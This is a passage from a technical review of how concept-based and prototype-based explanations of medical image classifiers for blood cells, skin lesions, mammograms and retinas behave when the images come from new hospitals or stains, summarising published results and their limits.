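In *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification*, He, Tang and colleagues (2025) measured how much accuracy a bottleneck model can lose on new medical images. For white blood cells, they trained models on the PBC collection to predict 11 concepts, such as the colour of the cytoplasm (the material around the nucleus), and one of five cell types. They tested the models on two collections with other stains and imaging devices, Scirep (2,019 images) and RaabinWBC (4,339 images). For skin disease, they trained on 3,479 images from Fitzpatrick 17k with 22 concepts, and tested on 656 images from Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), which covers uncommon diseases and a wide range of skin tones.

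The results depended strongly on the image network used for g. With ResNet34, the accuracy for blood cells was 99.77% on PBC, 80.29% on Scirep and 37.35% on RaabinWBC. With VGG16, the accuracies were 99.71%, 84.10% and 75.06%. Both models had the same concepts, the same training images and a linear f, so the concept list alone does not determine how well a bottleneck model transfers. On skin images, accuracy fell from 77.72% to 62.89% with ResNet34 and from 75.28% to 65.72% with VGG16.

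He and colleagues attribute much of the problem to concepts that look different in the new images. Cytoplasm is mostly blue in PBC but often pink in RaabinWBC. The network might fail to recognise the new colour and return an arbitrary value, or it might correctly predict "pink" while the weights in f still reflect what pink meant for the cell type under the old stain. In the second case, a haematologist who checked the concept would find nothing to correct. Other concepts scored too low in the new images, such as the absence of granules in monocytes, which is a useful sign of that cell type.

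Small errors in many concepts can also add up. If each of 11 concepts is 95% accurate and the errors are independent, 43% of cells (1 − 0.95¹¹) have at least one wrong concept. A weighted sum of the concepts can still give the right answer despite some of these errors, but a rule that requires every concept to be right cannot. Skirzyński and colleagues showed this with a model that checks Sudoku boards using 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. Lowering the image resolution made each concept only a few percentage points less accurate, but it raised the share of boards with at least one wrong concept from a quarter to more than half.

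Average accuracy across concepts can hide errors in the concept that matters most. In the robot experiment, a simulated expert and a language model each gave the correct value for about 80% of the concepts. The expert's corrections achieved 42% of the possible improvement, but the language model's achieved only 11%, because most of its errors were in the concept that most often needed correction. A hospital therefore needs a separate accuracy figure for each concept.

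### Flagging and repairing shifted concepts

He and colleagues developed a repair that requires a few new images with a known diagnosis but no concept labels and no retraining. Before the model leaves its original site, the developer records the mean c̄ and standard deviation σ of every concept score for each class. The new site supplies N images per class, for example four. For each class, the method flags a concept if

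standard deviation of (c̄, c₁, …, c_N) ≥ τ × σ

where c₁ to c_N are the scores for the new images. He and colleagues set τ to 1.1 for blood cells and 1.4 for skin. If the method flags a concept in more than half of the classes, it sets the score to zero for all future images. It doubles the score of any other flagged concept whose original mean for that class was above 0.5.

Suppose a concept had a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1 for one type of blood cell. New scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, together with the old mean, have a standard deviation of 0.19. This is above the limit of 0.11, so the method flags the concept. If all four new scores are 0.4, the standard deviation is only 0.08 and the method misses the change, although the average score has doubled. Eight new scores of 0.4 would lower it further, to 0.06. The rule therefore detects scattered scores better than a uniform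 shift, which a different scanner might cause.

Using only four images can also cause false alarms. If the scores are normally distributed and nothing has changed, the rule will flag about 12% of the 55 combinations of cell type and concept by chance. A reviewer suggested a formal statistical test, but He and colleagues said in their published reply that they had kept the rule because it was simple and worked.

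The table compares the repair with fine-tuning, which continues training the whole model. Both methods used the same new images, four per class.

| Image network and new collection | Accuracy without changes | After masking and doubling | After fine-tuning | Accuracy on PBC after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, Scirep | 84.10% | 84.25% | 88.01% | 97.42% |
| VGG16, RaabinWBC | 75.06% | 76.05% | 86.89% | 96.16% |
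| ResNet34, Scirep | 80.29% | 81.72% | 90.59% | 92.16% |
| ResNet34, RaabinWBC | 37.35% | 54.99% | 75.71% | 62.96% |

Fine-tuning was more accurate than the repair on the new blood cells in every case, but it lowered accuracy on the old ones, while the repair barely changed it. That loss matters only if one model has to serve both sites. On skin images, the repair did better than fine-tuning when both used eight images per class (70.13% against 64.94% with ResNet34). More images did not always help the repair. On RaabinWBC, the repaired ResNet34 fell from 54.99% to 50.86% when the number of images per class rose from four to eight.

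The stronger argument against fine-tuning is that the concept scores may no longer measure the concepts they are named after, because fine-tuning used only diagnosis labels. A model could raise its accuracy by turning "cytoplasm colour" into a general score for one cell type. The skin collections have concept labels at both sites, and in their reply to the reviewers, He and colleagues report using these labels to correct the models' concepts step by step. Accuracy rose with more corrections for the original and repaired models, but hardly rose or even fell for the fine-tuned ones. They gave no figures.

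This result suggests that f still responds sensibly to correct concepts after the repair. It does not show that the concept predictions are correct, and the repair cannot correct them because it leaves g unchanged. Doubling a concept's score from 0.4 to 0.8 adds no evidence from the image. It has the same effect on the diagnosis as doubling the concept's weight, so the repaired model no longer gives the concepts their original importance. Scirep and RaabinWBC have no concept labels, so nobody could test whether the repaired explanations for blood cells were true. He and colleagues offered heat maps that were more concentrated on the cell, but a model can use the right part of the image and still predict the cell's granules incorrectly. One reviewer of the paper objected that the explanations remained unreliable after such a large shift.

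Another weakness of masking is that the remaining concepts may still carry information from the removed one, as Enouen and Galhotra (2025) point out in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*. If the stain also affects the scores for granules and for the nucleus, setting "cytoplasm colour" to zero removes that concept from the explanation, but the stain still influences the diagnosis. Their method therefore retrains the model after an expert has marked the unwanted concepts. It gives more weight to training images that break the usual association between the unwanted concept and the diagnosis, and alters some of the others. In tests on data with known misleading associations, this improved accuracy in the worst-performing group by up to 26%. But the method requires training images, which a hospital with a finished product usually does not have.

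### Detecting a shift from the concepts

A hospital can also compare concept predictions without any labels of its own. Wijaya, Kazhdan and colleagues (2021), in *Failing Conceptually*, proposed an early method that runs g on images from the old and new sources and tests each concept for a difference in its predictions. It reports a shift if at least one concept differs significantly, and ranks the concepts by

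shift score = test statistic for the concept / sum of the test statistics for all concepts

In an experiment with generated pictures of simple shapes, the method scored "scale" highest when the shapes changed size, and horizontal and vertical position highest when they moved. Tests based only on the classifier's final output usually missed these changes, because the classifier's task was to name the shape, which did not depend on size or position. Similarly, a medical model's diagnoses could keep their usual frequencies while one of its concepts failed.

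However, the method detects changes in the predictions without identifying whether the camera or the patients caused them. Wijaya and colleagues' models recognised most concepts almost perfectly, so a change in the predictions nearly always meant a change in the pictures, but clinical concepts are much harder to recognise. A hospital could use the ranking to decide which concepts a specialist should label first, but it would still need the labels to find the cause.

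### Adapting a model without labels

Choi and colleagues tried to correct all three kinds of failure after deployment, using only unlabelled images from the new source. For the missing diagnosis labels, they substitute the guesses of a foundation model. The method then processes the new images in batches, with three steps for each batch:

1. It changes the concept vectors until the scores for each guessed diagnosis have about the same distribution as they had at the old site.
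2. It adjusts the weights in f so that the model's diagnoses agree better with the guesses.
3. It adds a few new concept vectors, for which software then looks for names.

Of the five datasets in the experiments, only Camelyon17, a collection of lymph node tissue images, is medical. Two others contain small pictures of everyday objects with added noise or blur, and two contain animals against changed backgrounds. The largest losses were on pictures of birds. In the training pictures, water birds were always on water and land birds on land, and the new pictures reversed this. A bottleneck model fell from 97.8% to 32.0%, while a linear classifier on the same network's activations, without concepts, fell only to 54.1%. Adaptation raised the bottleneck model to 60.7%, which is where the paper's headline gain of 28% comes from.

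On Camelyon17, the models were trained on images from three hospitals and tested on images from another. Choi and colleagues computed the concept activations with two networks, BiomedCLIP, which was trained on data from many medical fields, and MedCLIP, which was trained on chest X-rays. The accuracies are averages over tumour and normal tissue.

| Network and type of model | Training hospitals | New hospital | New hospital after adaptation |
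|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP, no concepts | 92.1% | 93.7% | – |
| BiomedCLIP, colours and textures | 89.1% | 89.7% | 91.2% |
| BiomedCLIP, concepts learned without names | 97.0% | 95.0% | 92.5% |
| BiomedCLIP, concepts from a language model | 94.2% | 91.8% | 93.2% |
| MedCLIP, no concepts | 79.9% | 68.4% | – |
| MedCLIP, colours and textures | 76.9% | 67.4% | 67.6% |
| MedCLIP, concepts learned without names | 94.6% | 88.7% | 86.0% |
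| MedCLIP, concepts from a language model | 79.2% | 66.3% | 67.1% |

The medical results support the paper's conclusion that concept-based predictions are not inherently more robust. With BiomedCLIP, two of the three bottleneck models lost less than three points of accuracy at the new hospital, and the classifier without concepts lost none. With MedCLIP, most models lost about ten points or more. The choice of network therefore mattered more than whether the model had a bottleneck. Adaptation made little difference, and it lowered the accuracy of the models whose concepts were learned without names. Those models had been more accurate at the new hospital than the classifiers that supplied the guesses, so adaptation trained them on worse answers than their own. For the same reason, the first two steps of adaptation reduced one model's accuracy from 89.0% to 67.6% in a test with very noisy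 animal pictures.

Adaptation can also make an explanation less accurate while it improves the diagnosis. The first step assumes that the concept scores for each diagnosis should be distributed as they were before. If veils are less common in melanomas at the new clinic, the method will change the "veil" vector until the scores match the old frequency, and the vector will still be labelled "veil". Concept labels from the new clinic would reveal this, but the method does not use any.

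The second step can make f rely on a new artefact. In the bird pictures, concepts related to land began to count towards "water bird" after adaptation, because water birds now appeared on land. The explanation describes the adapted model correctly, but the background still influences the answer. In a skin clinic, f could similarly give weight to whatever happens to accompany melanomas there, such as ink. The third step had a better effect on the explanation. Three of the five new concepts for the birds were named "feathers", "wings" and "beak", which the original list lacked.

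### Clinical concepts during training

Developers can also try to prevent the problem by steering a network towards clinical features during training. Corbetta and colleagues did this for diabetic retinopathy with a second term in the loss:

loss = β × (error in the diagnosis) + α × (1 − cosine between a and â)

Here a is the image's activation at a chosen layer and â is the part of a in the space spanned by the CAVs. The term is small if most of the activation lies along concept directions, so it discourages the network from using other features. The training images need no concept labels, because the CAVs come from a separate set of edited images.

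A ResNet50 was trained on the APTOS collection and tested on five others. The figures are balanced accuracies, the average of the accuracy on healthy eyes and the accuracy on diseased eyes, so guessing gives 50%.

| Model | APTOS | Average of five other collections |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 96.8% | 57.2% |
| With the concept term | 94.7% | 58.3% |
| With a post-hoc bottleneck | 96.4% | 59.8% |
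| With both | 95.2% | 61.2% |

The combination recovered 4 of the roughly 40 points that the ordinary network had lost. The improvement was statistically significant, but the model was still not much better than guessing on several collections, reaching 54.8% on EyePACS, for example. The bottleneck added more than the concept term did, but it was a hybrid that also uses the activations directly to fit whatever the concepts miss. Its list of concepts therefore explains only part of each diagnosis, and the better accuracy does not mean that the explanation transferred.

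Corbetta and colleagues also found that the strength of the concept term is hard to choose. To the retinal images they added artificial markers, which matched the diagnosis in training and were reversed for testing. The settings that did best on validation images marked as in training gave almost no protection against the reversal, because a model could use the markers to classify those images accurately. Much stronger settings, which they had found with generated shapes, worked better. A developer who tunes such a method on data from one hospital may therefore choose a setting that leaves the model relying on that hospital's artefacts.

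*A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts* (Yang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) reported much larger gains with a bottleneck model called KnoBo. A language model uses medical articles to write 150 questions, such as whether an X-ray shows ground-glass opacity (a hazy area in the lung). A separate linear classifier for each question learns to answer it from a large collection of images paired with text. The X-rays are paired with radiologists' reports, and the skin lesion images with captions written by another AI model. The final layer computes the diagnosis from the answers, and an extra penalty pushes each of its weights towards the sign that a language model labelled as medically correct.

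The evaluation covered 20 datasets, half of them X-rays and half skin images. In ten of them, Yang and colleagues built a misleading association into the training data and reversed it in the test data. In one skin dataset, for example, all the positive training images came from one of two cities, Barcelona or Vienna, and all the negative ones came from the other. Across these ten datasets, KnoBo's accuracy on the reversed data averaged 32.4 points higher than that of a vision transformer, a common type of image network. The table gives the results for the two datasets in which the misleading feature was the source of the images.

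| Model | Skin, same association | Skin, reversed | X-ray, same association | X-ray, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 99.2% | 10.0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Hybrid post-hoc bottleneck | 100.0% | 26.8% | 99.6% | 8.2% |
| Transformer trained on the concept data, without a bottleneck | 99.6% | 27.9% | 95.0% | 31.8% |
| KnoBo | 88.2% | 77.5% | 91.6% | 52.3% |

The skin result is impressive, but the X-ray result is less impressive than the rise from 0.1% to 52.3% suggests. Half the test images are positive and half are negative, so guessing would give 50%. A model that ignored the source of the X-rays would do about equally well under both associations, but KnoBo lost 39 points, so its concept scores must still have contained information about the source. This is leakage again, even though Yang and colleagues trained the concept classifiers separately from the diagnosis.

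The comparisons also show that a bottleneck alone gives little protection, since the hybrid used the same concepts as KnoBo and still failed. Across the five misleading X-ray datasets, the vision transformer averaged 17.0% on reversed data, the transformer trained on the concept data averaged 55.1%, and KnoBo averaged 58.8%. Most of the gain on X-rays therefore came from learning the concepts on a large separate collection. The bottleneck contributed more on skin images, where the same three models averaged 47.6%, 59.1% and 70.5%, respectively.

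Associations rarely reverse completely between real hospitals, so these gains are larger than a typical change of hospital would bring. On the ten datasets without a built-in association, Yang and colleagues found that KnoBo was slightly better than the vision transformer for X-rays (73.1% against 70.2%) but worse for skin lesions (78.1% against 84.3%). They attribute the weaker skin results to the lack of a large collection of skin images with text.

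The blood cell experiment gives less support for using clinical knowledge. He and colleagues trained a second version of each model with an earlier method that uses extra labels to indicate which concepts clinicians prefer. With ResNet34, this lowered accuracy on RaabinWBC from 37.35% to 16.73%, below the 20% expected from random guessing among five cell types. The same method raised accuracy from 75.06% to 77.21% for VGG16 on RaabinWBC and from 80.29% to 83.01% for ResNet34 on Scirep. Accuracy fell slightly to moderately in the other three comparisons, including both with skin images. The 16.73% result may be partly due to an unlucky training run, but the six comparisons together show no consistent benefit.

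One possible reason for the difference is the data used to train the concept classifiers. KnoBo's classifiers for X-rays learned from a collection of 377,110 images, while He and colleagues trained theirs only on PBC, where the cytoplasm is mostly blue. Encouraging a model to use a clinically relevant concept could worsen its results if it recognises the concept only in one stain. The tests also differ, because Yang and colleagues changed which images went with which diagnosis, whereas a new stain changes how the concepts themselves look. Good results on Yang and colleagues' tests therefore do not guarantee good results with a new stain.

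A wrong rule about the weights can make correcting concepts less useful. Skirzyński and colleagues tested such a rule in the robot experiment by forbidding a negative weight for "has knees". The true weight was negative, but a developer could easily have thought otherwise, because both types of robot can have knees and the model could not recognise them reliably. The rule made the model more accurate before any corrections, since it no longer used a concept that it predicted no better than chance. But correcting every concept improved accuracy by only 1 to 2 points, compared with about 8 without the rule. In a hospital, a doctor could correct such a concept and see no change in the diagnosis. Developers who add such rules therefore need to compare the models with corrected concepts as well, because the wrong rule would look better on uncorrected predictions alone.

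## Whether the explanation still points to the right part of the image

Some explanations also mark where in the image the classifier found a concept, so a doctor can check the place as well as the name. IAIA-BL, the breast-mass classifier that compares a new mass with stored examples, marks the place with a heat map. When Moffett and colleagues tested it on images from two new sources, it still highlighted the mass but was much worse at naming the type of margin (the edge of the mass) than before.

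### From example margins to a diagnosis

A radiologist first draws a box around the mass. IAIA-BL receives the contents of the box plus 100 pixels on each side, scaled to 224 by 224 pixels. A network called VGG-16 computes the 14 by 14 grid of activations, and the classifier converts the squared distance d between each grid cell and each prototype into a similarity:

similarity = log((d + 1) / (d + ε))

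The constant ε prevents division by zero. A distance of 0.1 gives a similarity of about 2.4, and a distance of 10 gives about 0.1. The classifier then averages the nine highest similarities for each prototype, because signs such as spicules can appear at several places along a margin. Barnett and colleagues started with five prototypes for each type of margin and removed duplicates, leaving four circumscribed, three indistinct and four spiculated.

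A weighted sum of the similarities gives a score for each margin type. The last step, as Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) report in *Interpretable Mammographic Image Classification using Case-Based Reasoning and Deep Learning*, uses only these three scores:

malignancy score = −16 × circumscribed − 10 × indistinct + 6 × spiculated

probability of malignancy = σ((malignancy score − 155) / 100)

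The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. Suppose a mass scores −10 for circumscribed, −5 for indistinct and 5 for spiculated. Its malignancy score is then 240, which gives a probability of 70%. If the classifier misclassified the spiculated margin as circumscribed, swapping those two scores, the probability would fall to 8%, even if the heat map highlighted the same pixels.

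### Training the classifier to look at the mass

Barnett and colleagues first tried ProtoPNet, a general prototype network that had worked well on photographs of birds. On mammograms, some of its "spiculated" prototypes showed healthy tissue, and it used similarity to that tissue to decide whether a mass was spiculated. For IAIA-BL, they therefore added a location penalty to the training loss:

loss = margin error + 0.8 × cluster cost + 0.08 × separation cost + 0.001 × location penalty

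The cluster cost pulls activations towards a prototype of the correct margin type, and the separation cost pushes them away from prototypes of the other types. For the location penalty, a radiologist marked the relevant parts of the margin in a few training images (30 according to Barnett and colleagues, 15 according to Moffett and colleagues). In the other training images, the whole mass counts as the marked region. The penalty for one image is

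Σ (prototypes of the correct type) ‖mask × map‖ + Σ (other prototypes) ‖map‖

where the map is the grid of similarities enlarged to the size of the image, and the mask is 1 outside the marked region and 0 inside it. On a spiculated mass, a spiculated prototype incurs a penalty only for responding outside the marked region, while a circumscribed prototype incurs one for responding anywhere.

To measure the result, Barnett and colleagues defined activation precision:

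activation precision = highlighted pixels inside the marked region / all highlighted pixels

The highlighted pixels are the 5% with the highest values in a prototype's map. On the Duke University test images, IAIA-BL's activation precision was 0.94 when the marked region was the whole mass, compared with 0.51 for ProtoPNet. When only the relevant parts of the margin counted, the figures were 0.41 and 0.24. Each grid cell covers 16 by 16 pixels, so a map cannot follow a thin line exactly, but a precision of 0.41 still means that most of the highlighted area lay outside the parts the radiologist had marked.

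Activation precision uses only the prototypes of the mass's true margin type, whatever type the classifier chose, so it does not test whether that choice was correct. In an example from Barnett and colleagues, IAIA-BL called a spiculated mass circumscribed. The explanation highlighted a smooth stretch at the top of the margin and missed the spicules at the bottom. For this mass, activation precision would evaluate the maps of the spiculated prototypes, although the circumscribed prototypes led to the wrong answer.

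### The test on images from Emory and iCAD

Moffett and colleagues took the classifier that Barnett and colleagues had trained on mammograms from Duke and applied it unchanged to two other collections. The Emory University collection had 103 images from 58 patients. The collection from iCAD, which sells breast cancer detection software, had 425 images from 207 patients. The Duke test set had 78 images from 49 patients. Most of the Duke images came from GE machines, all the Emory images came from Hologic machines, and the iCAD images came from GE, Hologic and Siemens machines.

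They compared IAIA-BL with ProtoPNet and an ordinary VGG-16 network, both also trained at Duke. VGG-16 has no prototypes, so they made its heat maps with GradCAM and GradCAM++, two methods that use gradients to estimate which parts of an image affect an output. The marked region was the box around the mass in every case.

| Measure and model | Duke | Emory | iCAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin AUROC, IAIA-BL | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
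| Margin AUROC, ProtoPNet | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Margin AUROC, VGG-16 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Activation precision, IAIA-BL | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Activation precision, ProtoPNet | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| Activation precision, VGG-16 with GradCAM | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.16 |
| Activation precision, VGG-16 with GradCAM++ | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.43 |

The Duke and Emory AUROCs are averages over the three margin types, but the iCAD images are labeled only as having spiculated margins or not. For spiculated margins alone, IAIA-BL's AUROC was 0.96 at Duke, 0.73 at Emory and 0.70 on the iCAD images. At Emory it was 0.66 for circumscribed margins and 0.50 for indistinct ones, which is no better than guessing.

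There is no sign that IAIA-BL's attention to the mass made its naming of margins more robust. Its average margin AUROC fell by 0.32 at Emory, while those of ProtoPNet and VGG-16 each fell by 0.27. The confidence intervals are too wide to rank the three models.

Moffett and colleagues report two different AUROCs for IAIA-BL's malignancy predictions at Emory. One passage gives 0.84, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.74 to 0.94, and another gives 0.74, down from 0.84 at Duke. The 0.74 is almost certainly correct. The 0.84 and its confidence interval are identical to the Duke result, and they report an average fall of 0.12 across the three models. The other two models fell by 0.19 and 0.08, so IAIA-BL must have fallen by about 0.10 to produce that average.

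The paper also contains several minor inconsistencies. The conclusion gives 56 patients at Emory and 303 at iCAD, which differ from the numbers earlier in the paper, and the margin counts for the 78 Duke test images add up to 92. VGG-16's margin AUROC at Duke is 0.95 in the results table but 0.92 in the text. None of these differences would reverse the main finding that activation precision stayed high while margin AUROC fell sharply.

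The malignancy AUROC understates the practical effect on diagnosis. Moffett and colleagues set each model's threshold so that it missed fewer than 20% of the cancers at Duke, then kept that threshold for the other collections. IAIA-BL flagged 18 of 42 benign images at Duke (43%) but 65 of 76 at Emory (86%). VGG-16 flagged 17% of benign images at Duke and 57% at Emory. At Emory, both models missed only one of the 27 images with cancer. A hospital that installed IAIA-BL with its original threshold would have had a classifier that highlighted the mass almost perfectly but flagged nearly every mass as suspicious.

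### How much the heat maps establish

Moffett and colleagues conclude that interpretability can generalise even when performance does not, but their results support only the narrower claim that the highlighted area stayed inside the box. An IAIA-BL explanation also includes a statement of what the highlighted part resembles, such as a spiculated margin. The margin AUROC suggests that this statement was wrong much more often on the new images from Emory.

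Even the evidence about location is weaker than a score of 1.00 suggests. Moffett and colleagues noticed that Emory's boxes were looser around the mass than those at Duke and iCAD, and they acknowledge that a larger box makes a high score easier. If the picture given to the classifier extends 100 pixels beyond the box on each side, a square box 300 pixels wide fills 36% of the picture, and one 500 pixels wide fills 51%. Highlights scattered at random would therefore score about 0.36 and 0.51. Activation precision also rose at Emory for ProtoPNet and for both kinds of VGG-16 heat map, as expected if the boxes were the cause.

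The mass is also in the centre of every picture, since the radiologist's box determines the crop. A classifier whose maps were always brightest in the centre would score well at any hospital. ProtoPNet's lower scores show that a prototype network does not automatically highlight the centre, but not whether IAIA-BL highlights the mass or just the centre of the crop. Moving the crop so that the mass lies near a corner would test this.

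Moffett and colleagues also argue that reliance on background tissue cannot explain IAIA-BL's losses, because its highlights stayed on the mass. They contrast it with ProtoPNet, whose activation precision they say dropped, but their table shows it rising from 0.56 to 0.77 at Emory and barely changing on the iCAD images. ProtoPNet's maps were still less precise than IAIA-BL's at every site.

The larger problem with the argument is that a highlighted cell can depend on pixels far outside the highlight. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues, 2023) calculates that each cell after VGG-16's last pooling layer is affected by 52.5% of the image on average. IAIA-BL omits that layer, so its figure should be slightly lower. Enlarging the grid to the size of the image hides this dependence by giving each cell a small area of its own.

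Carmichael and colleagues measured the consequence on photographs of birds. They started from random noise and restored the original pixels in order of their brightness on the heat map, brightest first. With the usual enlarged map for VGG-16, they had to restore 55.5% of the pixels before the similarity to the prototype returned to its original value. In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) altered only pixels outside the highlighted region and found that this could weaken a prototype's response or move the highlight elsewhere.

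These experiments did not use mammograms or IAIA-BL, whose location penalty may reduce the effect, but they show that activation precision cannot rule out an influence from the background. A more direct test would replace the tissue around a mass with tissue from another mammogram and measure how much the margin scores change. A classifier could pass this test and still depend on the machine, because differences in sharpness or contrast between machines alter the margin itself.

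Finally, the test on the new collections treated the whole box around each mass as the marked region, so it did not measure whether the highlights lay on the informative part of the margin. Moffett and colleagues drew these boxes around mass outlines that iCAD's annotators had traced. The same outlines could be used to measure what share of the highlighted pixels lies close to the edge. Checking the prototypes themselves would also help. *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models* (2024) proposes a framework for scoring mammography prototypes against medical knowledge, because earlier studies had judged them mainly by a few examples.

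### Why the margin names may have failed

Part of the fall in margin AUROC may come from the labels. One radiologist labelled all the margins at Duke, for both training and testing. Several radiologists labelled those at Emory and iCAD, and the Emory labels came from routine clinical reports. A classifier that had learned one radiologist's habits would seem to get worse when tested against other radiologists' labels, even if it assessed margins in the same way.

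Published figures on agreement between radiologists give an idea of how large this effect could be. Cohen's kappa measures agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Barnett and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists' agreement with one another on margins ranged from 0.48 to 0.65. IAIA-BL reached 0.74 with its own radiologist. If two groups of radiologists use a label equally often, and their disagreements are unrelated to how clear the margin looks to the classifier, then

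AUROC with the new labels = 0.5 + kappa × (AUROC with the old labels − 0.5)

Label disagreement alone would lower the Duke AUROC for spiculated margins from 0.96 to 0.72 with a kappa of 0.48, and to 0.80 with a kappa of 0.65. The measured values were 0.73 and 0.70, so disagreement could account for most of the loss. It explains the loss for indistinct margins less well. Their AUROC would fall from 0.93 to 0.71 with the lower kappa, but the measured value was 0.50, and the upper limit of its confidence interval was 0.62.

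This calculation probably exaggerates the effect, because radiologists disagree most about borderline masses, which the classifier also tends to give middling scores. Even so, the classifier's ability to recognise margins may have declined much less than the AUROC did. Having the Duke radiologist relabel the 103 Emory images would show how much of the drop in AUROC comes from the labels.

The way radiologists draw boxes could affect the names as well as the location score. A looser box makes the mass smaller in the scaled picture and its margin harder to see. In a preliminary experiment on a public collection, Barnett and colleagues found that the AUROC for spiculated margins was 0.80 with 100 extra pixels around the box and 0.64 without them. The framing of a mass can therefore matter a great deal, but the experiment did not test boxes as loose as Emory's.

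Moffett and colleagues also point to the small number of training images. The Duke collection had only 516 masses with the three margin types, including those kept for testing, so the new collections probably contained kinds of mass that were not in IAIA-BL's training images. Some may not have fitted its categories, because Barnett and colleagues had left out masses with obscured or microlobulated margins, and iCAD's "non-spiculated" group may include them.

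The iCAD images cannot be used to measure how well the classifier separates malignant from benign masses, because only two of the 449 masses were benign and both had spiculated margins. With each model at its Duke threshold, IAIA-BL missed 11% of the cancers, VGG-16 missed 30% and ProtoPNet missed 34%. IAIA-BL's low miss rate is less impressive because the same threshold flagged most benign masses in the Emory images.

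### Retinal explanations after adding a date or logo

Adding a mark to an image tests the effect of a single change, whereas a change of hospital alters many things at once. Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptSMILE*, used such marks to test explanations of retinal photographs. They took ten images from each of four public datasets (HRF, APTOS, ODIR5K and IDRiD) and studied three concepts: lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye.

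The study examined two systems that extract concepts from an image. MedSAM is a segmentation model, which outlines structures, and Qwen2.5-VL is a vision-language model, which answers written questions about an image. Neither produced a diagnosis in this study, so the results concern whether a system finds a concept in the same place, not whether a diagnostic classifier uses it.

ConceptSMILE divides each photograph into about seven regions and blacks out 50 different combinations of them. It records how each combination changes the system's confidence in a concept, and fits a second model that estimates the importance of each region. Mollapour and colleagues did this for the original image and for copies with a date or the logo of Britain's National Health Service. They then compared the explanations:

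overlap = regions in both explanations / regions in at least one of them

The table gives the range of overlaps across the four datasets.

| Concept | MedSAM, date | MedSAM, logo | Qwen2.5-VL, date | Qwen2.5-VL, logo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optic disc | 0.96–0.98 | 0.45–0.99 | 0.43–0.67 | 0.43–0.67 |
| Blood vessels | 0.66–0.72 | 0.25–0.43 | 0.60–1.00 | 0.43–1.00 |
| Lesions | 0.43–0.60 | 0.25–0.51 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.67–1.00 |

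With MedSAM, the explanation for the optic disc hardly changed when the image had a date on it, but the explanation for vessels changed substantially when the image had a logo. Qwen2.5-VL's explanations were most stable for lesions. A single stability figure for either system would hide these differences. A result from one dataset also may not hold on another. For the optic disc, MedSAM's overlap when the image had a logo was at least 0.91 on three datasets but only 0.45 on IDRiD.

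Random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the low values, because the standard deviation of the importance scores was always below 0.02 when Mollapour and colleagues repeated the analysis on unchanged images. But the overlaps are coarse. With about seven regions, replacing one or two can change the result greatly, and 11 of the 48 published values are 0.43, or three sevenths. Ten images per dataset are also too few to rank the datasets.

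Adding a date or logo to an image simulates only one kind of acquisition shift. The retina, camera and patient stay the same, so a high overlap does not show that the explanation would still point to the right part of the image with a different camera or population.

A high overlap also doesn't mean that the original explanation was right. Mollapour and colleagues also tested whether regions that contained a structure received higher importance than the others. For MedSAM's optic disc on IDRiD, the overlap after adding a date was 0.98, but the AUROC was 0.43 or 0.21, depending on how they weighted the altered images. The explanation was stable but pointed to the wrong regions. For vessels on the same dataset, the AUROC was 0.76 or 0.91, but the overlap was only 0.66 with a date and 0.43 with a logo.

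## Testing explanations on classifiers whose target is known

An explanation can be stable and still wrong, as MedSAM's explanation for the optic disc was on the IDRiD photographs. People could spot that mistake because the disc is visible in the photographs, but they can't check which features a melanoma classifier uses just by looking at the image. Researchers therefore build control classifiers, whose target they know in advance, and test whether an explanation method identifies the target. They either plant an artefact in the training images or train a network to detect a single clinical concept.

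### Association and intervention

*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* illustrates why explanations need to be tested on classifiers whose target is known. For a model that separated normal from abnormal chest X-rays, one of the top concepts was "wiring", and the best-matching images showed pacemaker wires and ECG leads. This is a plausible shortcut, because doctors attach such devices to patients they already believe to be ill. But X-rays with wires probably also show more disease, so the "wiring" direction may partly represent disease. Removing the wires from the images and measuring how the output changes would help separate the effect of the wires from that of disease.

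A concept is associated with the output if images that have it receive higher outputs, on average, than images that lack it. An intervention changes the concept in an image and leaves everything else alone. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the effect of an intervention with the notation of causal statistics. The two quantities are

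association = E[f(I) | C = 1] − E[f(I) | C = 0]

effect of intervention = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

where f(I) is the output for image I, E is the average, and C is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. The term do(C = 1) means that the experimenter puts the concept into the image instead of selecting images that already have it.

Goyal and colleagues give the example of a network that distinguishes vertical from horizontal bars. In the training images, 90% of the vertical bars were green and 90% of the horizontal bars were red. Suppose the network classifies every bar correctly, with an output of 1 for vertical and 0 for horizontal, and there are equally many of each. The average output is then 0.9 for green bars and 0.1 for red ones, an association of 0.8. When Goyal and colleagues recoloured the bars, the network's predictions stayed the same, so the effect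 of colour was zero, but TCAV gave colour a score of 1.0.

They suspect that the correlation between colour and class misled TCAV. Most green examples in such a dataset are vertical bars, so a CAV for "green" would also point towards "vertical". TCAV changes the activation by a small step, but the direction of that step comes from an association in the concept examples, and the step may not correspond to any change a person could make to the picture.

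Changing the image avoids this problem only if the change alters nothing but the concept. Recolouring a bar is easy, but adding a blue-whitish veil to a mole requires a network that generates images. That network also learns from images in which veils appear alongside other features, so it may add those features as well. Goyal and colleagues warn that a generator used to add a bicycle may also add a car.

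### Planted artefacts

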